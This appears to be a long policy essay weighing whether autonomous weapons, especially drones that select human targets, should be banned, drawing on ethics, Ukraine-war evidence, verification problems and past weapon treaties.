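Some critics would object to an autonomous weapon even if it were predictable and its commander accepted full responsibility. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made this case to the Human Rights Council in 2013, and the philosopher Peter Asaro made a similar one in 2012. They hold that only someone who can understand what it means to take a life should decide to kill a person. A machine only compares sensor data with a profile, and the commander who launched it does not know whom it will find. They conclude that the killing is wrong in itself, even if the target was lawful and the machine made no mistake.

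The obvious objection is that war has always killed people whom nobody considered individually. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is inside, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) argues that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory, so it cannot make autonomous weapons worse.

Artillery is a better example for this purpose than mines, because most states have banned anti-personnel mines. Sparrow thinks such mines are wrong partly because nobody decides who will die. A gun crew chooses the time and place of the strike, but it may do so on little evidence, while the commander of a drone that seeks people may have watched its small search area for hours. The difference is therefore one of degree, and tight limits on time and area would reduce it.

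Another version of the argument concerns motives. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* cites the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who argue that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to code and that machines cannot act for the "right" reasons. But soldiers sometimes fire out of hatred, and their hatred does not make a lawful shot a crime. The best reply is that something unexpected, such as an enemy starting to cry, can move even a hateful soldier to mercy, while a machine can hold back only in response to things its software can recognise.

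Following the dignity argument may also lead to more deaths. Suppose that in the same battles, machines would wrongly kill eight civilians and soldiers would wrongly kill ten. A strict believer in dignity would still forbid the machines and accept the two extra deaths. This is not absurd, since many people would forbid torture even if it sometimes saved lives. But others will think that the two lives matter more than who or what made the decision, and no test of the machines could settle the disagreement.

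Supporters also disagree about how much to forbid. ESIL describes a broad principle that only humans should make decisions affecting people's lives, physical integrity and property in war. This would rule out nearly all autonomous attacks, because even a target such as a radar may have a crew. A narrower version covers only weapons that search for people. It is easier to turn into a treaty but harder to justify, because when a munition recognises and destroys a tank, nobody considers the soldiers inside individually either.

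Campaigners have looked for a legal basis for such moral concerns in the 1899 Martens Clause. Under the clause, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Human Rights Watch wants weapons reviews to apply it. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that treaties now cover so much that the clause is very unlikely to make a weapon unlawful by itself. It is also hard to prove what public conscience requires, so dignity works better as a reason to adopt a new rule than as evidence that one already exists.

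Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) concludes that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban. The argument is more convincing for drones that target people than for munitions that target radars.

### Whether machines would obey the law better

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that soldiers sometimes kill unlawfully out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge. A machine has no such feelings and does not need to protect itself. If engineers could also program it to follow the law, it might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, in which case a ban would lead to more deaths. Schmitt and Thurnher cite Arkin's suggestion that a machine could sacrifice itself to make a hidden fighter reveal his position. Brown (2016), in *Out of the Loop*, also suggests that machines might be better suited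 to the task than people.

The United States adds that AI can combine data from several sensors, aim at a precise part of a target and let commanders wait longer. It compares this to a safety system that takes control of a plane when it is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

People make terrible mistakes. In 1994, American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq after flying close to look at them and mistaking them for Iraqi ones. But this was a misidentification, not an act of revenge, and machines misidentify things too.

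Emotions can also restrain people. Human Rights Watch argues that compassion can stop soldiers from killing civilians, and that a dictator could order robots to fire on a crowd that troops would refuse to shoot. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that unchecked emotions contributed to atrocities in Rwanda and the Balkans. Both points are true, but neither shows which effect is larger. Machines that feel no hatred could therefore prevent some of the crimes soldiers commit against orders, but they would still carry out the crimes commanders order.

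The least certain claim is that engineers can build autonomous weapons that comply with the law. The ICRC notes that enemies will try to hack and deceive these weapons, which makes them less reliable in war than in peacetime. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that enemies have always deceived soldiers too, and that the law cannot demand more of machines than of people. That is reasonable, but someone then has to compare how machines and people perform.

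A good comparison would require machines and soldiers to attack similar targets in similar places, against an enemy who tries to fool both. Commanders would probably send machines on the easier missions, which would make the machines look better than they are. Independent investigators would have to find out who died and whether each attack was lawful. If 2% of soldiers' attacks and 1% of machines' attacks were unlawful, investigators would need about 2,300 attacks of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test.

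The public evidence by late 2026 falls well short of this. The US submission gives no casualty figures. It says militaries have used systems such as Patriot and the naval system Aegis for decades "without legal controversy", but Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The ICRC points out that militaries have mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, away from civilians and with an operator watching. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how drones that search for people in towns would perform.

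Other evidence suggests that humans perform better, but it does not settle whether machines would obey the law better. In the Pentagon's 2024 data, analysts identified objects correctly more often than Maven did, but the data measured image recognition, not lawful conduct. A Russian drone reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, but a single case cannot show how often such killings happen. The claim that machines would be more lawful remains a plausible hypothesis, and militaries hold most of the data that could test it.

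A lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths. If soldiers carry out 1,000 strikes and 2% are unlawful, that is 20 unlawful strikes. If machines are cheap enough that a military uses them to carry out 3,000 strikes, and only 1% are unlawful, that is 30.

Good evidence for Arkin's claim would undermine the accuracy argument for a ban, but only for the kinds of weapon and battlefield studied. It would support careful testing and approval of each new weapon, but would not affect the dignity argument.

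### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgment

The law of war uses both fixed rules and flexible standards. It forbids biological weapons even against enemy troops, but leaves commanders to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. The difference is like that between a speed limit and a duty to drive carefully. A speed limit sometimes needlessly slows a good driver on an empty road, but it is easy to apply and hard to dispute.

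A simple model shows when a ban on a type of weapon would do better than reviewing each use. Suppose everyone obeys the ban and the reviewers' decisions. Then the ban saves more lives if

e × H > (1 − f) × B

where H is the number of lives that all the harmful uses would cost, B is the number that all the beneficial uses would save, e is the share of the harm that reviewers fail to prevent, and f is the share of the benefit that they block by mistake.

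With invented figures of H = 200, B = 90 and f = 0.1, careful reviewers who miss 10% of the harm would allow 20 deaths and save 81 lives, so reviewing each use is better than a ban. If they miss 60%, they would allow 120 deaths and still save 81 lives, so a ban is better. The two policies are equal when reviewers miss about 40%.

Reviewers under pressure are more likely to miss harmful uses. In a war, they have less time and their commanders want the weapon. The US directive allows officials to waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent, which is when mistakes may be most likely. In the war on Iran, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence because they were in a hurry. People under pressure also break fixed rules, but they find it harder to persuade themselves that they are complying.

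Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. If a military does not publish its reviews, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers miss 10% of the harm or 60%. Outsiders could more easily criticise a government for buying a type of weapon it had promised not to buy, although proving how a weapon selected its target can be difficult. A flexible standard can also weaken gradually, as each approval makes the next one look normal. The ICRC (2026) warns that without clear limits, future practice could erode existing protections.

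Fixed rules forbid harmless uses, and engineers can design around them. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that the duty to choose the least harmful weapon has "a fair degree of elasticity", and this flexibility is useful when a weapon has many lawful uses. If states banned all radar-hunting munitions, they would lose a large benefit, including the munitions' use over empty seas, where they endanger few civilians. States would lose much less by banning weapons that rewrite their own target lists, because few commanders would want a weapon they could not rely on.

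Whether to ban drones that seek people is harder to judge. A ban might mean giving up a large military advantage, but reviewers could easily misjudge how a drone would respond to wounded and surrendering people in places they had never seen.

The table applies the arguments to these three weapons, assuming that each argument is sound.

| Argument | Predictable radar-hunting munition | Weapon that rewrites its own target list | Drone that seeks people |
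|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law is enough | Better review | Better review, or already unlawful on the ICRC's reading | Better review |
| Accountability gap | Better review | Ban | Ban only if nobody can foresee its choices |
| Dignity, broad version | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Dignity, narrow version | No ban | Ban if it could add people to its list | Ban |
| Machines could be more lawful | Better review | Better review | Better review |

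Only the broad dignity argument supports banning nearly all autonomous targeting. It would require giving up weapons that most governments already accept, even those with a good safety record. The accountability gap and the narrow dignity argument support bans on different sets of weapons. A predictable drone that hunts people, launched by a commander who accepts the blame, could overcome the accountability objection Sparrow made in 2007. Heyns and Asaro would still object to it, and so would Sparrow, based on his 2016 article.

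Someone who is unsure whether machines would comply with the law better than humans could support a temporary ban. In 2013 Heyns called on states to suspend work on autonomous weapons while they agreed on rules. A suspension would require governments that want the weapons to provide evidence that they would comply better, and it could end if that evidence were good enough. It would not satisfy people who object on grounds of dignity, because they would want the ban to stay regardless of the test results.

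## Whether a prohibition could hold in war

A ban on autonomous weapons would have to hold in wars where breaking it could help one side win. Most public evidence on how strong that temptation is comes from Ukraine, where both armies depend on drones and try hard to jam each other's radio links.

### What pushes armies towards autonomy

A small attack drone usually needs a radio link to its pilot. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, explains how easily that link can be lost. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres, and use larger transmitters to cover much wider areas. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes disable Ukrainian drones. Even a working link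 can lag by two or three seconds, long enough for a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour to move 33 to 50 metres.

The usual answer is software that flies the drone for the last stretch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot selected a moving car on a screen, the software locked on, and the pilot let go of the control stick. The software flies the last 500 metres, which would take about 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour.

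CSIS found that this kind of navigation raises the share of attacks that succeed from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. The study's headline figure, which Breaking Defense (2025) also reported, is a smaller three- to four-fold gain. The size of the gain depends heavily on how well the pilots did without the software. A drone operator who kept statistics for War on the Rocks found that 43% of sorties hit their target, or 20–30% counting missions the unit had to refuse. A crew that already hits 43% of the time would less than double its success rate by reaching 80%. The figures for the software also come partly from companies that sell it, and they count a hit anywhere on a tank as a success, even if it misses the thinnest armour.

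A ban on weapons that select their own targets would still allow drones that guide themselves to a target the pilot has chosen after jamming cuts the link. Armies can also avoid jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, though the cable adds weight and limits range. Jamming is therefore a strong reason for autonomous guidance but a weaker one for autonomous selection, which becomes attractive mainly when the pilot loses the link before finding a target.

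Speed is a better argument for letting machines choose, at least in air defence. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that a Ukrainian interceptor shot down a Russian Shahed attack drone in a process that was 95% automated from launch to impact, though a person still clicked once. Tsvok, the official in Hunder's *Ukraine's Defense AI Chief Predicts 'New Paradigm' of Warfare*, expects that AI could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down. But a Shahed has nobody on board, so a ban on targeting people would not affect the interceptor.

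Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is harder to reconcile with a ban. Russia has far more, and *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, wants robots and drones to do the fighting wherever possible (NV, *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*). Guidance software cuts the time needed to learn a system to between 30 minutes and a day, but a pilot must still find each target, and a strike by one small drone can occupy three to six people. A drone that finds its own targets would free most of them.

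### How far full autonomy had spread by late 2026

Ukraine keeps a person in the loop for combat decisions, and its rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. It has reportedly tested such targeting at least once. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) cites a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry who described a test two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died.

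The account comes from a drone manufacturer, and in August Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated it as unconfirmed. If it is true, by mid-2024 Ukraine had a crude drone that could hunt people and did not use it routinely. This is some evidence that an army under severe pressure can hold back from using such a weapon, although the reason may be that the drones did not work well enough.

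Russia uses drones with simple homing software on a very large scale. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025. The early Molniya reportedly cost around $300, and every mass-produced version has this software. Once an operator locks on to a target, the drone continues the attack even if the link fails. The software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, but does not distinguish a tank from a bus.

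The V2U, by contrast, can apparently choose its own targets. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) quotes Ukraine's military intelligence agency as saying that the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". Russia began using it in February 2025, according to Just Security. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms, has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres and navigates by comparing its camera footage with stored images of the ground.

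CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. The best evidence comes from the wreckage of V2U drones. Those that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, and UNITED24 Media reports that operators could use a Ukrainian SIM card to fly the drone by hand. Those from October and November had no modem or any other outside link, so nobody could have steered them or approved their targets after launch.

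Much less is known about what the V2U looks for. CSIS says it reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available program for detecting objects in images, and can recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion. This description is odd because YOLOv5 normally sorts objects into named classes. Nobody outside Russia has published the V2U's target list, its error rate or its rules for handling several targets at once. Calibre Defence cautions that the drone's ability to attack by itself depends on how well its makers trained the software. The Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify targets.

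Reports of attacks on civilians do not supply the missing evidence. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly detected a crowd of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and attacked. CSIS takes this as a sign of autonomous group decisions, but V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator could have intervened. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises Ukrainian press reports that V2Us injured people at a market. The drones may have misidentified the shoppers as soldiers, or someone may have programmed them to attack any crowd, which would be a war crime by whoever gave the instruction.

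Autonomous attacks have continued since then, including the one that reportedly killed three civilians in July 2026. On 2 December Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but does not say whether the drones over Kyiv did so. There is no public count of such attacks. Both sides routinely use software that pursues a target chosen by a person. Russia also uses software that chooses the target itself, but outsiders cannot measure how widely.

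### What happened in Libya

Some writers say a Turkish Kargu-2 drone carried out the first autonomous attack on people, in Libya in 2020. The claim comes from a few sentences in a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts, which wrote that the drones were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. But the panel mentioned them alongside remotely piloted drones, and it did not document any strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its target or say that such a strike killed anyone.

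The manufacturer's denial does not settle the matter either, because a manufacturer describes how customers are supposed to use its product, which may not be how they use it. Without records from the drones or their operators, the case shows only that autonomous attacks were plausible in 2020. More than five years later, nobody has published evidence that would show whether one took place.

### Why compliance is hard to check

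Treaty inspectors would face the same problem as in the Kargu-2 dispute. They can count missiles and measure a warhead, but the same drone can either wait for a pilot to choose a target or select one itself, so examining the drone may not show whether a pilot chose the target.

Ukrainian manufacturers sell autonomy as an add-on. The ZIR kit, a module about the size of a bar of soap, fits many kinds of drone and can recognise infantry, tanks and civilian cars. A pilot can use it to lock on to a target, and its maker is developing it to search a zone and attack without a communications link. An inspector who opened the drone would find much the same camera and computer whether it could only lock on to a pilot's target or could also search for its own. The software would be hard to inspect because Ukrainian companies encrypt it to stop Russia from copying it. Engineers also retrain it often,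 and CSIS counts around 400 types of drone in Ukrainian service.

One remedy is to log every attack. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies store a sealed record of each one and give an international body a digital fingerprint of the record. If investigators later asked about an attack, the army would have to produce a record that matched the fingerprint. This could work quite well for drones like the Lupynis, because the pilot selects the target while the link still works and the ground station can record the choice. The fingerprint would reveal later editing, but not a record that was false from the start or an attack that nobody logged. An army could also blame a missing record on jamming.

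Another approach is to regulate features that inspectors can see. A treaty might, for example, require a working radio on any drone that can fly for more than ten minutes. Ukraine's examination of the V2U shows that investigators can check for a modem even in wreckage. But an army could fit a modem and never switch it on. The rule would also ban fibre-optic drones that a pilot controls throughout the flight, unless states wrote an exception. Limits on flight time or warhead size would be easier to check, but they would also apply to drones under close human control.

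Restricting the supply of chips has not worked so far. Despite sanctions and export controls, Russia builds its V2U drone around a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. Of the AI-related processors that CSIS traced in Russian drones, 57% came from American companies. Most such parts are ordinary commercial electronics.

That leaves inquiries after an incident. Investigators would not need to examine every attack. If a share v of an army's attacks breaks the ban and investigators can fully reconstruct n attacks chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one violation is

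P = 1 − (1 − v)^n

If 2% of attacks break the ban, reconstructing 50 randomly chosen attacks gives a 64% chance of finding at least one violation, and reconstructing 150 gives a 95% chance. These are small samples in a war that uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, but a random sample is hard to get. An attacking drone usually destroys itself, and the attacking army has the best evidence of who chose the target and can keep investigators away from the units it wants to hide. In practice, the enemy examines most of the wreckage, and it has reasons to find a violation.

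Compliance would be easier to check in peacetime. Companies advertise weapons to customers, governments publish tenders, and soldiers and engineers talk to journalists. An army would struggle to buy 50,000 drones that hunt people, train crews to use them and write a manual without anyone finding out. The text that states adopted in September 2026 forbids only use, and a treaty that did the same would give up most of this advantage.

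### Lasers, mines and cluster bombs

States have banned weapons before without being able to inspect every army. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which belongs to the same UN convention as the Geneva talks, has no inspectors. It forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. China had already put such a weapon on the market, and the United States had one in development. Both later joined the protocol, as did Russia, and no army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular weapon.

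Armies gave up little when states banned blinding laser weapons, because the ban covered a purpose that people found horrifying but left nearly all of the technology available. A laser that blinds a soldier needs a clear line of sight, and soldiers with the same view can usually use a rifle instead. The protocol also allows the lasers that armies valued, such as those that measure distance and guide bombs, and does not cover accidental blinding from their use.

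The 1997 mine treaty required states to give up more, because anti-personnel mines are cheap and slow an attacking army even when nobody is there to fire at it. The treaty defines them simply, as mines that a person sets off, and more than 160 countries joined. Members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, and legal trade nearly stopped. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the stigma still affected American policy for years.

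After Russia laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave the mine ban treaty. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The treaty does not let a country complete its withdrawal while it is fighting a war. This rule is meant to stop states from leaving just when the ban matters most, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave before one starts. Ukraine, already at war, said in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, so the Russian threat did not make withdrawal inevitable.

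The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans shells and bombs that scatter many smaller explosives, because those that don't explode on landing can kill civilians years later. Over 100 states joined, but not the United States, Russia or Ukraine. The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and both Russia and Ukraine have used them in the war. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention.

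That convention exempts munitions that contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, if each weighs more than 4 kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Governments therefore accepted these weapons partly because their sensors find their own targets, which would leave fewer unexploded bombs in fields. Campaigners for a new treaty have to persuade some of the same governments that such sensors are dangerous.

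| Condition | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons that target people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low | Moderate, and higher near Russia since 2022 | High for armies that rely on artillery | Potentially high where jamming is heavy |
| Clear line | Fairly clear: built to blind permanently | Very clear: a person sets it off | Clear, with a technical list of exceptions | Clear in words, but hidden in software |
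| Stigma | Strong before wide use | Strong, after many civilian deaths | Strong among members | Growing, with few documented victims |
| Major powers | United States, Russia and China joined | None of the three joined | None of the three joined | United States and Russia oppose binding rules |

Low military value seems to have mattered most. Only the lasers met this condition, and theirs is the only one of the three bans that the major powers accepted. Stigma helped in all three cases, but it did not keep Lithuania or Poland in the mine treaty once their governments thought mines might help stop an invasion. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, and the lasers differed in other ways too, such as that no army had come to depend on them.

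Autonomous weapons that target people provoke moral revulsion, as blinding lasers did, but they are also militarily useful, as mines were. A ban on them, like the laser protocol, would leave much of the technology alone, because armies could keep their interceptors, radar-hunting weapons and guidance software. Delay will make a ban harder to achieve, however. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the US military is creating new job categories and career paths for "autonomous warfighters". Officers who have built careers on a weapon will defend it, and states will not finish drafting a text in Geneva before 2028.

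### What a one-sided ban would cost

A country that obeys a ban may lose soldiers, or a war, to one that ignores it. The hit rates from Ukraine don't show how large this danger is, because they compare manual control with software that guides a drone after a pilot has chosen the target. Of 100 drones, about 15 might hit under manual control and 75 with the software. If 80 hit when drones chose their own targets, a ban on such drones would mean five fewer hits per 100, not 65, because the country could still use guidance software. Nobody has published the real figure for drones that choose their own targets.

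The saving in people could matter more. As an invented example, suppose a crew can fly four guided drones in an hour and hit with three of them. If the same crew could launch 40 self-directed drones in that hour, even a 30% hit rate would give it 12 hits. An army short of soldiers would therefore be strongly tempted to use autonomous weapons, even if they were less accurate than its pilots. The other 28 drones would miss, crash or hit something else, and if civilians were nearby, many could die.

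A treaty could let members suspend the ban if an enemy broke it. This would protect them from being exploited, and the fear of retaliation might deter some violations. But suspension would work badly for these weapons because their use is hard to prove. One government could sincerely believe that a drone had chosen its own target, another could deny it, and both could end up using the weapons. Allowing suspension only after an independent finding would prevent some false alarms, but a country under attack would probably not wait for one.

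Restraint and development both carry risks, though opponents of a ban sometimes write as if only restraint did. Fedorov, as quoted by razomua.media, called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and said that countries possessing them would be protected. Nuclear weapons may deter attack because everyone knows roughly what they would do and few countries can build them, but neither is true of a drone with a $300 airframe. If one side's advantage lasts only until the other copies the software, both could spend heavily and end up no safer.

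The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and its budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion. Much of that money would go to drones that people control, so the request does not measure a race towards full autonomy. But buying those drones would make such a race easier, because software could later turn many of them into autonomous weapons.

### Accidental escalation and cheap mass attack

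Two countries that both use autonomous weapons might also start fighting by mistake. A patrol drone could misread a manoeuvre as an attack and fire, the other side's machines could fire back, and people would find out only after the exchange. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a war game that tested a version of this. Experts played the governments in a future crisis in East Asia in which autonomous systems were common, and the speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The report also suggests that machines might deter an enemy less than soldiers do, because a government that risks only machines signals less resolve.

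A single game with invented weapons shows how such an accident could happen, but not how likely it is. There is also some evidence that governments can keep mistakes from escalating. NATO and Ukraine did not fight over the Ukrainian drones that hit a Latvian oil facility in May 2026, but they were on friendly terms and had time to talk. Two hostile navies with automatic defences a few kilometres apart might not have that time.

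A ban on targeting people would do little about this danger, since the first shots would probably be at ships, aircraft or drones. Rules that keep autonomous weapons out of disputed areas in peacetime, or that require a person to approve any attack on another country's forces before a war begins, would address it more directly. They would also hamper militaries less once both sides are already fighting.

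The other danger is that autonomy lets a few people carry out large attacks on people. If each small drone needs three to six people, an attack by 10,000 at once would need 30,000 to 60,000, all of whom would have to take part and keep quiet. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long warned that weapons that choose their own human targets would remove this limit. A small group could then kill as many people as it could afford drones for. Jamming would not stop such an attack, although nets, interceptors and bad weather might.

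This argument supports a ban on targeting people more clearly than the argument about accidents does. It also gives the major powers a selfish reason to accept such a ban. They can already kill large numbers of people in other ways, so they have more to lose than to gain if every small state and militia can do the same. Similar reasoning helped persuade the United States to give up biological weapons in 1969. But the argument depends on governments thinking about the next twenty years, which a government losing ground this month may not do.

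### Which line would hold best

A rule that keeps the decision to launch nuclear weapons with people has the best chance of holding in war. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. The United States has committed to the rule unilaterally, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule is almost impossible to verify, because no nuclear power will let foreigners inspect its command software. It holds because each government wants to keep it, whatever the others do. A government's desire to keep it would weaken if it came to fear a strike too fast for its leaders to respond to.

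States could most easily agree to ban weapons that rewrite their own target lists. Such a ban would not affect the drones used in Ukraine, and it would prevent few of the attacks that now worry people.

A ban on targeting people would prevent more, and soldiers could understand it without a technical manual, but violations would be harder to prove. Capturing a drone whose software can recognise people would not be enough, because a drone also needs to recognise people to spare them. Investigators would have to find the instruction that tells the drone what to do after it recognises someone. A drone with no modem, a stored profile for human bodies and an order to attack whatever matches would be strong evidence, while one that happened to hit a motorcyclist but had a working radio and a profile for "vehicles" would not.

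The ban would probably hold best among countries at peace. Their armies would not order the weapons, and their companies could not sell them openly. In a long war against an enemy that had never joined, the ban would come under the same strain as the mine treaty, and some members would leave or cheat. Even then, a government that broke the ban would have to write the software and find and train crews during the war, instead of taking finished weapons out of storage.
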